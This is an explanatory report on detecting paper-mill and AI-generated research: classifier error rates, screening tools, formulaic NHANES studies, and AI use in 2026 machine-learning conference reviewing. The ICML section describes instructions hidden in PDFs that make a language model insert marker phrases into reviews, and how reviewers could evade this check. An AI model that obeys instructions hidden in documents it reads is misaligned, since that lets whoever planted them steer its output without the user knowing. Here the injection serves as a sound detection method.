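Most cancer papers don't come from *Cell* or Scandinavia. Paper mills imitate honest, routine studies, such as one from a Chinese provincial hospital on a single gene in stomach cancer. Such a study shares its topic, vocabulary and structure with the fakes, but the controls included almost nothing like it. The software may therefore have learned partly to distinguish elite research from routine research, or one country's writing habits from another's.

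Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this risk but find some reassurance in the software's errors. Of the mill papers it missed, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. They reason that software biased against Chinese authors would not miss so many of their papers. The comparison is misleading because missed papers can come only from the mill half of the test set. If few of the controls had first authors in China, as the selection rules imply, the 47% overall means that around 90% of the mill papers did, which matches the share among the missed papers.

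The screening results give better evidence of the software's false positive rate. It flagged only 2% of American cancer papers and about 1% of all papers from the early 2000s, so its false positive rate in those groups cannot be much higher than those figures, even if every flag was wrong. It flagged 36% of 497,672 papers from China, so the same reasoning does not rule out a very high false positive rate there.

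### How many flagged papers would be genuine?

Even if the measured error rates hold, the value of a flag depends on how common mill papers are. Suppose 300 of 10,000 papers, or 3%, come from mills. At the first test's rates, the software would catch 260 of them (87%) and wrongly flag 423 of the 9,700 genuine papers (12 in every 275). Of the 683 flagged papers, 62% would be genuine.

| Mill papers per 10,000 | Error rates used | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Genuine share of flags |
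|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (3%) | Held-back papers | 260 | 423 | 62% |
| 300 (3%) | Image investigators' lists | 262 | 84 | 24% |
| 1,500 (15%) | Held-back papers | 1,299 | 371 | 22% |
| 1,500 (15%) | Image investigators' lists | 1,308 | 74 | 5% |

Scancar and colleagues cite reports that paper mills account for anywhere from 2% to 46% of a journal's submissions. They estimate that if the true share were 10%, about 30% of flagged papers would be flagged wrongly. The share of wrong flags differs so much between the two tests because the false positive rate was 4.4% in one and 0.9% in the other. The higher rate is based on only 12 wrongly flagged papers, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%.

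Working backwards from the 9.87% of papers flagged, the same arithmetic puts the share that mills produced at 6.7% with the first test's error rates and 10.4% with the second's. If the software wrongly flagged 7.5% of genuine papers, the older estimate of 3% would be enough to produce the 9.87%. That figure is therefore a weak guide to how much of the cancer literature is fake. The rise over time is more reliable, although some of it may reflect honest researchers moving into the topics that mills copy.

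Three journals at one major publisher already use the classifier on cancer submissions. Their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone. The journals do not tell authors about flags, so that paper mills cannot adjust their templates, but this also means an honest author cannot respond to the suspicion unless the editor raises it.

### Tortured phrases, wrong genes and reused images

When the classifier flags a paper, it gives the editor a probability but no reason, while several other methods identify a specific fault that a person can check.

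The Problematic Paper Screener, a website that the Toulouse computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac launched in 2021, searches about 130 million papers for tortured phrases such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". By September 2025 its list had passed 7,500 phrases, according to Notman in Chemistry World, and one of them, "surface region" for "surface area", had turned up in 42,500 papers. Because a single match proves little, the site lists only papers with at least five such phrases or one plainly absurd one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise", according to its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*. Only 3% of the papers with any match qualify. Volunteers read them and report the bad ones on PubPeer.

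Journals have been slow to act on the results. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) counted more than 18,000 papers with five or more tortured phrases. Journals had retracted 2,900 of them. The search also returns false positives. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the website with a new stand-alone version, checked 200 results by hand and found 48 false positives. They traced these to faulty queries and to the way the underlying database indexes symbols and figures.

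Checks on DNA sequences catch errors that readers would probably miss. Gene studies use short strands of DNA or RNA to detect a gene or switch it off, and the papers print the sequences. A program called Seek & Blastn extracts each sequence and compares it with genome databases. The comparison can show that a strand matches a different gene from the one the paper names, that it matches no human gene, or that a supposedly inactive control matches a human gene. Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* that the program had found wrong sequences in 712 of more than 11,700 papers.

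They then checked two high-impact cancer journals by hand, because one of them, *Molecular Cancer*, usually puts its sequences in supplementary files that the program handles poorly. They found errors in 91 of 500 *Molecular Cancer* papers and 21 of 52 *Oncogene* papers, though they had picked the *Oncogene* papers using keywords for types of RNA they already suspected. The results support the classifier's finding that prestigious journals are affected too. However, honest researchers also make such errors by pasting the wrong line or copying a faulty sequence from an earlier paper. A better sign of a mill is the same error across many similar papers. Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, describe formulaic gene studies that shared the same wrong control sequences.

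Cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories grow and exchange, offer a similar check. Other cells often contaminate or replace them, and the international register now lists 608 misidentified lines (Weiskirchen, 2026, *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*). An honest laboratory can easily use one of these without knowing, but it cannot grow a line that does not exist. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, found 23 cell line names in published papers that matched no indexed human line. Some may be typing errors, as the title suggests. The same team also checked 36 papers on a single RNA molecule and found wrong sequences in 56% and misidentified cell lines in 17%.

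Image-checking software compares the images in a manuscript with one another and with published ones. The American Society for Microbiology used a commercial tool, Imagetwin, on 2,627 accepted manuscripts at its 15 journals over a year from March 2023. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, report duplicated images in 248 of them, or 9.4%. They give the rate as 3.9% because they divide by a larger total of 6,416 accepted manuscripts.

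Most duplications were honest mistakes, such as forgotten placeholder images, and the authors could correct them. Only about 5% involved images from earlier publications, where reuse by a mill would tend to show. The society withdrew six acceptances. Resolving a problem took staff about 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards, so screening saved labour even though it caught few suspected frauds. The tool could not check graphs or drawings.

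### Screening across publishers

Some checks look at a submission's authors and references rather than its science. They test whether the authors' institutions and email domains exist, whether the authors have earlier retractions, and whether the references are real and relevant. Clear Skies, which sells a tool called Papermill Alarm, also uses network analysis to look for links between suspicious papers, as banks do with fraudulent accounts. Its chief executive, Adam Day, told Notman that about one paper in 50 shows signs of coming from a mill, though the company has a commercial interest in that estimate.

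Paper mills often send the same manuscript to more than one publisher, which no publisher can detect from its own submissions alone. The STM Integrity Hub, run by the trade association for scientific publishers, compares submissions across publishers and gives them shared screening tools. Hub staff told Notman that participating publishers attribute about half of duplicate submissions to mills.

The Hub screened more than 20,000 manuscripts a month in May 2024 (The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Research Integrity Hub*, 2024). By September 2025 it was screening 125,000 a month, with 15 tools and more than 35 publishers (STM, 2025), and by June 2026 it was screening 200,000, with 20 tools and more than 50 publishers (STM, 2026). In both 2025 and 2026, STM reported intercepting about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions a month. If the figures for both years are right, the share of manuscripts intercepted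 fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. But the 2026 document still dates its data to September 2025, so STM may not have updated the count.

The 1,000 figure is an estimate by the participating publishers, according to AIP Publishing, which joined the Hub. If Day's one in 50 applied to the Hub's submissions, 200,000 manuscripts would include about 4,000 from mills. Either the Hub misses most of them, editors reject many for other reasons, or the vendor's estimate is too high. Nobody has published error rates that would show which explanation is right.

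Screening tools can share data, so running twenty of them does not give twenty independent checks. Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Clear Skies, the Hub and several other vendors among the users of its phrase list, so two warnings about one manuscript may come from the same match. People still have to investigate the warnings. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report commissioned by STM and based on interviews with publishers, describes managing false positives as unfinished work because too many create unsustainable workloads. Some large publishers employ more than 100 people on research integrity, which a small journal cannot match.

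### When mills stop reusing material

Paper mills keep costs down by reusing sentences, sequences, images and contact details, which makes them detectable. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt et al., 2024) mapped papers by the similarity of their abstracts. Retracted papers clustered in a few areas, including cancer drugs and microRNA, and in one small region 11.8% of all papers had been retracted.

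A language model can write a fresh abstract for every fake at almost no cost, and without tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* explains that paraphrasing software produced these phrases years before ChatGPT, though some people treat them as a sign of it. If new papers contain fewer of them, that could just be because mills have better software. AI-text detectors such as Pangram cannot replace screening for tortured phrases, since many honest authors use the same models.

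Retraining the classifier would help only after a delay, because it learns from retracted papers. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, report that retraction comes about 34 months after publication on average. By the time journals have retracted enough papers built on a new template to retrain the classifier, the mills may be using another. Mo and colleagues list fluent fabricated text and newly generated images among the blind spots of current tools.

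AI-altered images can now fool specialists. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse the results shown in 52 published images of mouse tumours or western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. This typically took five to ten attempts. Twenty-four experienced researchers then tried to tell real from altered images and were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. The best of three commercial detectors scored a fake above a real image 79% of the time. The team kept only successful fakes. The detectors were general-purpose, so a specialist tool might do better.

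Proofig, which sells specialist detection software, claims in *AI-Generated Image Detection* that its product catches 97.68% of AI-generated western blots and wrongly flags 0.002% of real ones. Other products have performed much worse in independent tests. Gosselin (2025) found in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* that one free detector caught 96% of fakes but also flagged 46% of real blots.

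Luo and colleagues want journals to require the original, uncropped images and to check when and how they were made. The *International Journal of Cancer* similarly requires a laboratory report that confirms the identity of cell lines. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports that this rule helped keep out mill papers, but mills began to invent reports or reuse other people's. The journal now accepts only reports that include the original instrument traces. Souren and colleagues advise authors not to publish those traces, because mills would copy them.

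## Mass-produced papers from public health data

Faked images and invented cell lines can expose a paper mill, but a paper based on a public health survey avoids that risk because its data are genuine. Anyone can download data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which the US government interviews, examines and runs laboratory tests on about 10,000 people in each two-year round. The latest release has more than 700 variables. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, points out that such respected data give a paper instant credibility.

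### From download to manuscript

An author picks an exposure, such as vitamin C in the diet, and an outcome, such as depression. Free packages for the programming languages R and Python fetch the data. Logistic regression, a standard method, estimates how the odds of depression change as vitamin C intake rises. The author usually repeats the regression several times, gradually adding factors such as age, sex, smoking and education. Each estimate comes with a p-value, the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none existed. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A chatbot can write the paper around the table of results. For the next paper, the author replaces vitamin C with another variable or swaps the exposure and the outcome.

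Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, had language models rewrite three published NHANES papers, changing the group studied and adjusting the numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, plus about two more to correct errors. The plagiarism checker iThenticate found that 14–26% of each manuscript's text overlapped with earlier publications, but no more than 5% with any single one, too little to trigger an automatic warning. The team does not suggest that the manuscripts would have passed a responsible journal's editors and reviewers.

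Checks on images, DNA sequences and cell lines don't apply to a paper based on survey data. Its statistics may also be correct, though limited in what they show.

### A thousand comparisons with no real effect

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 pairs of exposure and outcome, and no real relationship exists in any of them. Chance alone gives about 5% of the tests a p-value below 0.05, so the analyst can write 50 papers, about half of them reporting harm and half protection. All 50 are wrong. The total depends on how the analyst works:

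| What the analyst does | Expected papers |
|---|---|
| Tests each pair once and writes up every p-value below 0.05 | 50 |
| Tests each pair in three separate sets of survey years and writes up any success | 143 |
| Writes up only results that recur, in the same direction, in a second independent dataset | about 1 |
| Divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests | 0.05 |

The second row treats the three tests as independent, which is reasonable because NHANES recruits new participants for each round.

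A reviewer who receives one of the 50 papers sees a single test with a p-value of, say, 0.03, and cannot tell from the manuscript that 999 other tests were run. Journals would receive the same 50 papers without any dishonesty if 1,000 researchers each tested one pair and only those with a significant result wrote it up.

At four hours each, the 50 papers would take 200 hours to write. Three reviews of each paper would require 150 reviews and, if reviewers accepted 22% of invitations as they do on ScholarOne, about 680 invitations.

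Careless analysis produces more false positives. NHANES recruits people in clusters from selected areas, so participants resemble one another more than people in a random sample would. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the survey, warns that analysts who ignore this design will overestimate their precision and may report differences that are not significant (NCHS 2026). At the usual 5% significance threshold, more than 5% of their comparisons with no real difference would then appear significant.

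### What the PLOS Biology study found

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two literature databases for papers with formulaic titles, which had to include "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept papers that linked a single factor to a health condition and found 341 published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024.

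These papers averaged about four a year until 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The increase began before language models could have caused it, since authors must have finished most of the 2022 papers before ChatGPT's release that November. Ready-made software and career incentives probably explain the early growth.

The share of papers with a primary affiliation in China rose from 2 of 25 between 2014 and 2020 to 292 of 316 from 2021 onwards. The team suggests that incentives in China may explain the rise, or that small networks may be producing very large numbers of manuscripts.

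To estimate how many findings might be due to chance, Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers that linked some factor to depression and treated them as 28 tests in one study. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. For the kth smallest of 28, the limit is 0.05 × k ÷ (28 × 3.93), where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28. The 13th smallest p-value, 0.002 for inflammatory bowel disease, is below its limit of 0.0059. The next two, both 0.008, exceed their limits of 0.0064 and 0.0068, and all the larger ones exceed theirs. Thirteen of the 28 associations therefore remained statistically significant.

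The result depends on the number of tests. The figure of 28 includes only published associations, and the true number of tests is unknown but probably much higher. A higher number would lower every significance threshold, so fewer than 13 associations might remain significant.

Many papers also used only some of the available survey years. The team examined 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score based on blood cell counts, and found that ten had left out years for which NHANES had data on the condition studied. Two of the ten looked for a link between the index and diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although diabetes data were available for 1999–2020. An author might have a good reason, such as needing another variable that the survey did not collect in every round, but unless the paper gives one, a reader cannot tell whether the author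 tried several periods and reported only the one that gave the desired result.

The narrow title search missed most NHANES research. Maupin and colleagues counted 2,535 papers that used the survey in 2022 and 5,182 in 2024. Many of these papers are presumably sound.

### The same paper six times

Maupin and colleagues also looked for papers that tested the same exposure against the same outcome in the same national population. They found 411 such papers from January 2021 to July 2025, covering 156 exposure-outcome pairings. Six papers in one year tested the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle, against chronic kidney disease. Duplicates rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while NHANES papers as a whole doubled. In 67 cases, a journal published a paper on a pairing it had already covered.

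Repetition can make a weak finding look well supported. Three of the duplicates reported that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. A more careful NHANES analysis found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful one had two. News media have also reported a link between vitamin D and depression in women under 35 based on NHANES data, according to DocCheck, a German website for medical professionals.

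Correcting for multiple tests would not have removed this error if the p-values had been small enough, because poor diet could produce the association in any sample. Researchers who pool published studies must now look for such problems themselves. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, advises them to treat formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and no correction for multiple tests as warning signs.

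### Other datasets, and who writes the papers

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined papers based on 36 health datasets in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They looked for more papers than the earlier trend predicted, shifts in where authors worked and increases in formulaic titles. Nine datasets showed signs of exploitation by paper mills. These include NHANES, the UK Biobank, the Global Burden of Disease study (estimates of illness and death around the world) and FAERS, the American database of suspected drug side effects.

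The nine datasets produced 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. Output grew 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold elsewhere. The growth extends well beyond one American survey, but the excess is not a count of bad papers, since some datasets may have become more popular.

Mendelian randomisation is also easy to repeat. It uses genetic variants that affect an exposure, such as cholesterol, as stand-ins for the exposure. People inherit their variants more or less at random, so a link between these variants and heart disease suggests that cholesterol contributes to the disease. The method can be powerful, but a common version needs only published summary results from two genetic studies, so an author can test one exposure and outcome after another as quickly as with NHANES. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses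 of Big Data Repositories* (2025) describes many such papers as offering no biological mechanism and little other evidence of cause. The journal also questions whether extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study's supplementary tables count as original research.

Much of this output may not come from paper mills. Peter Degen and colleagues began investigating when one of their papers, on a statistical method, suddenly attracted many citations from Chinese papers about the global burden of disease. In *Paper mill or paper mine?*, they checked the full text of 713 articles for software version, shared code and data, and declarations of AI use, and compared the figures in 180. They found no sign that a single mill was behind the surge. Many of the articles appeared to come from independent authors using shared tools, possibly including a Guangzhou company's product that combines AI writing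 with ready-made analysis code for specific health databases.

The evidence is tentative, because more than 99% of authors did not publish their code. Maupin and colleagues, by contrast, see no plausible explanation for the surge in duplicate NHANES papers except that people are buying authorship from the same sources. Software that offers thousands of customers the same menu of exposures and outcomes would also produce duplicates, so Degen's explanation deserves more weight than they give it. If Degen is right, the problem is also harder to solve, because independent authors using legal software don't form a ring that investigators can break up, as Hindawi broke up a ring of editors.

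### What publishers have done

Frontiers published 22% of the papers in Suchak and colleagues' collection, more than any other family of journals, and 29% of Maupin and colleagues' duplicates. It has since adopted one of the strictest rules. According to its 2025 statement *Cutting through fast-churn science*, it began requiring independent validation for Mendelian randomisation studies of health datasets in July 2024, and in 2025 extended the requirement to all papers based on simple queries of public data. Authors must supply new experiments or additional data from their own institution.

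Mendelian randomisation submissions to Frontiers fell 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025. By then Frontiers had rejected 5,513 of them, as well as 1,382 NHANES manuscripts since May 2025. The rejections have continued. Elena Vicario, who heads research integrity at Frontiers, said the publisher had rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a single year, over 3,000 of which used NHANES. Those figures come from a MedPage Today article summarised in the Taiwanese news report *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026).

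An editor can apply this rule in minutes, because the only test is whether the manuscript contains new data. If a desk rejection costs $20, as Vines assumed, 12,000 rejections would cost about $240,000 and take no reviewer time.

The rule may not reduce the total number of such papers. Maupin and colleagues suspect that publishers' restrictions have diverted weak manuscripts to other journals. The 2025 total of 23,005 papers from the nine datasets is consistent with that, although journals had accepted some of them before the stricter rules took effect.

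PLOS revised its policy in September 2025. According to its statement, submissions must meet common standards on the research question and the age of the dataset, and authors should include a standard reporting checklist. DocCheck describes a harsher practice, in which PLOS editors automatically reject papers based on public datasets unless the authors have done further work to show that the results are robust.

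### Researchers without laboratories

Frontiers' rule also excludes honest researchers who have no laboratory and no patients to study. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* acknowledges that open datasets are especially valuable to people early in their careers. The required experiment also may not suit the question. No laboratory test can establish how common untreated high blood pressure is among Americans, which is the kind of question NHANES exists to answer.

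Frontiers replies that "strong safeguards need not discourage legitimate analysis". Its statement includes no estimate of how many rejected manuscripts were sound, so this claim is hard to assess. Simone Ragavooloo, who works on research integrity at Frontiers, accepts that many authors probably mean well and are trying to meet the demands of a system that rewards output.

A less restrictive rule could require authors to repeat their result in a second public dataset. A researcher with only a laptop could test an American finding in the separate Korean survey of the same name. By the arithmetic above, this would reduce 50 chance findings to about one. It would not remove errors that affect results in both countries, such as the effect of poor diet on the vitamin D result. Someone with enough computing power could still get 50 papers by testing 40,000 pairs.

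Requiring authors to publish their code would take honest researchers little effort and would show which survey years and adjustments they used. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that data sharing is a frontline defence against fraud. NHANES data are public, so any reader can rerun an analysis if the author supplies the code, which is impossible when a study's data are private. But the code for one published test would not reveal the tests that the author discarded.

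### Restricting the data

Registering a hypothesis before the analysis would expose discarded tests, but when anyone can download the data, nobody can tell whether an author tried the comparison before registering it. Suchak and colleagues therefore want data providers to issue access keys and application numbers, and to require authors to cite an auditable account number in their papers. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, similarly argue that free data, like other public goods, need protection from exploitation.

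The UK Biobank already requires researchers to apply for access, yet it is among the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues identified. Part of the reason may be that Mendelian randomisation can use published summary results, which researchers can get without applying. Access controls would probably work better for NHANES, where analysts need the individual records.

NCHS has decided to keep NHANES open. In its January 2026 guidance, it cites a 2018 law that requires federal agencies to make data public by default, and says that analysts and the institutions that publish an analysis are responsible for its integrity. The guidance lists technical points for editors and reviewers to check, including survey weights, the clustered design and changes in laboratory equipment. Checking these would catch many careless papers. But the list does not cover whether the research question is worth asking,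 and a competent analyst could satisfy every point while reporting any of the 50 false findings.

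## AI-written papers and reviews at the 2026 machine-learning conferences

The main machine-learning conferences work like journals. Researchers submit full papers, volunteers review them within a few weeks, and an acceptance counts as much as one from a leading journal. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). To find enough reviewers, ICML relies partly on reciprocal review, which requires authors to review other people's papers.

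Three conferences tried to enforce different rules on AI use in their 2026 rounds. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) mostly acted against invented references and poor reviews. ICML punished reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. One track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) rejected papers that appeared to be largely AI-written.

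### ICLR: invented references and poor reviews

ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models but required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for whatever they submitted, including the model's mistakes. Those who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

After submitting a paper, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of its reviews and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, ran all 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews through its detector. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, the software classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, but it classified only 9% of the papers as more than half AI text. Reviewers had to read five papers each in two weeks, which may explain why they used AI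 more heavily than authors did.

The 21% figure is probably close to the truth. Pangram tested its software on more than 10,000 reviews from the 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and it classified none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited. The company claims a false positive rate of one in 10,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop*. At that rate, the software would wrongly flag about eight of the 75,800 reviews. Even at a rate of 0.5%, only about 380 of the 15,899 flagged reviews would be false positives.

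Reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot polished are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues cite Saha and others, who ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often labelled polished human reviews as AI-written. ICLR allowed polishing if reviewers disclosed it, so a flag did not prove that a reviewer had broken a rule.

In its response on 19 November 2025, ICLR (2025) said it would desk-reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, or that contained invented references or false claims. It would use AI detectors only to flag papers for area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, and would act only if the chairs found concrete evidence. This made the disclosure rule hard to enforce by itself, because an area chair would find little evidence in an undisclosed AI-written paper without obvious mistakes.

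ICLR's later account shows that enforcement did focus largely on references and poor reviews. Software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It produced many false positives, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and program chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for all reasons combined. ICLR says the reference checks partly explain why the rate was higher than in earlier years, but does not give a separate count of those rejections.

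ICLR ran two detectors on its reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classified as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, much as they would treat a review being only a few lines long. Reviewers that area chairs repeatedly flag for poor work will lose their place in the reviewer pool. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the wording but judged the paper sensibly.

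ICLR also asked authors to report bad AI reviews, but authors have little reason to report generous ones. Scores in fully AI-generated reviews averaged 4.4, compared with 4.1 in fully human ones.

### ICML: marker phrases in the manuscripts

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025 and offered two policies for 2026. Under the no-AI policy, reviewers could not use language models, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Under the limited-AI policy, they could use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

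Authors could insist on the no-AI policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the no-AI policy, 34% preferred the limited-AI policy and 50% would accept either. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed, and about 63% got the no-AI policy. According to the organisers' post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), no reviewer who strongly preferred the limited-AI policy had to follow the no-AI policy.

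To catch violations, the organisers adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted in the model's answer, the review usually contained both phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

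The main advantage of this method is that false positives barely depend on how people write. Pangram's software analyses the writing itself, so it may repeatedly flag an innocent person who happens to write like a chatbot. With random phrases, an honest reviewer can match only by luck. If every honest review contained eight of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both of the paper's phrases were among those eight would be 8/170,000 × 7/169,999, or about one in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-AI policy, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 10,000, the same figure the organisers calculated.

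ICML's organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and deleted those reviews. For 51 of these reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained both phrases, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. It also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each paper's nominated reciprocal reviewer was among those caught.

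Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that the 497 papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers, then corrected the number of reviewers to 398 on 26 March 2026. The other 108 had also broken the rule, but were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so no papers were rejected because of them. The numbers of flagged reviews, flagged reviewers and rejected papers did not change.

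### How much AI use ICML missed

The marker phrases catch only careless reviewers. Someone who retyped the model's points, deleted an odd phrase or noticed the hidden instruction would escape, and the method was public for almost the whole review period, so reviewers could learn how to avoid it. Models also didn't always follow the instruction, though in the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most did so more than 80% of the time. Earlier, Rao and colleagues had got an invented citation into 98.6% of AI-generated reviews, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after a second model paraphrased them.

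Kim and colleagues measured AI use in two other ways. They surveyed participants anonymously after the review process ended, leaving out the people ICML had caught, and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. The Pangram figures in the table come from reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to a policy.

| Sign of AI use | No-AI policy | Limited-AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review contained both marker phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
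| Reviewer reported using AI in the survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram classified the review as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The no-AI policy reduced AI use but fell far short of eliminating it. Some of the 51.8% may come from grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated. The survey's 22.5% may be too low, since the 1,486 respondents were volunteers and winners of the conference's top reviewer award were overrepresented. Kim and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for the overrepresentation and got 23.3%, but they could not correct for reviewers unwilling to admit to cheating. If the survey figure holds for the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the no-AI policy, ICML caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the policy.

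Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses of AI blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and unclear boundaries. Under the limited-AI policy, 36.5% still reported at least one prohibited use, most often asking a model to suggest feedback or questions for the authors.

### Did the no-AI policy change decisions?

ICML also ran a randomised trial on papers whose authors had accepted either policy, moving 1,686 at random to the no-AI policy and leaving 15,191 under the limited-AI policy. It accepted 27.0% of the no-AI group and 26.5% of the limited-AI group, and their average review scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews in the limited-AI group were 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, apparently in part because of their length.

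A second comparison covered 940 papers that had reviews from both randomly assigned groups of reviewers. Scores, reviewers' confidence and area chairs' ratings were nearly identical between the two groups.

The trial tested rules on AI use, not AI use itself. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written in one randomised group of reviewers and 35% in the other, and with so small a difference the trial would miss most of any effect AI had on scores. It does suggest that a no-AI rule, enforced as ICML enforced it, has little effect on which papers are accepted. It cannot show whether either group made better decisions, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

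### Reciprocal review as a sanction

A journal can do little about a volunteer who submits a chatbot's review except stop inviting that person. A conference with reciprocal review can also penalise the reviewer's own paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that every submission had to include the nomination of a qualified reviewer, and that anyone with four or more papers had to review or take on another organising role. A reviewer who failed in these duties could have all their papers rejected.

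This also helps match the supply of reviews to demand. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ideal as reviewing as much as one is reviewed, or about three reviews for each paper submitted, but notes that no one can track or enforce this across separate conferences and journals. A single large conference can at least require its own authors to do some reviewing.

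The punishment also falls on people who did nothing wrong. A doctoral student can lose a paper because a co-author submitted a review written by a chatbot. ICML went further for other abuses, such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers or many slight variations on one idea. It reserved the right to reject every paper by anyone named on an offending submission, and told heads of research groups that not knowing would not excuse them. This gives senior researchers a strong reason to read papers that carry their names, but the penalty may be too harsh for someone with a minor part in a large collaboration.

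Compulsory reviewers may also put in less effort than volunteers. Of the 506 people ICML caught, 79% were reciprocal reviewers, but without knowing their share of the whole pool, we can't tell whether they cheated more than others. Enforcement also wasted reviewing time, because some of the 497 rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and area chairs may have had to replace the reviews that ICML deleted.

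### NeurIPS: AI-written position papers

Position papers argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new results. NeurIPS (2026) required authors in its 2026 position paper track to write the final text substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes, and to disclose how they had used AI. The track's chairs reasoned that authors who submit AI-generated text shift the work of checking it onto reviewers, who cannot tell whether the authors have verified each line.

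The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words by default and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the share of windows flagged. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so it scores 80% if the software flags 16 of them. A score of 100% suggests that AI text appears throughout the paper, but a model may not have written every sentence.

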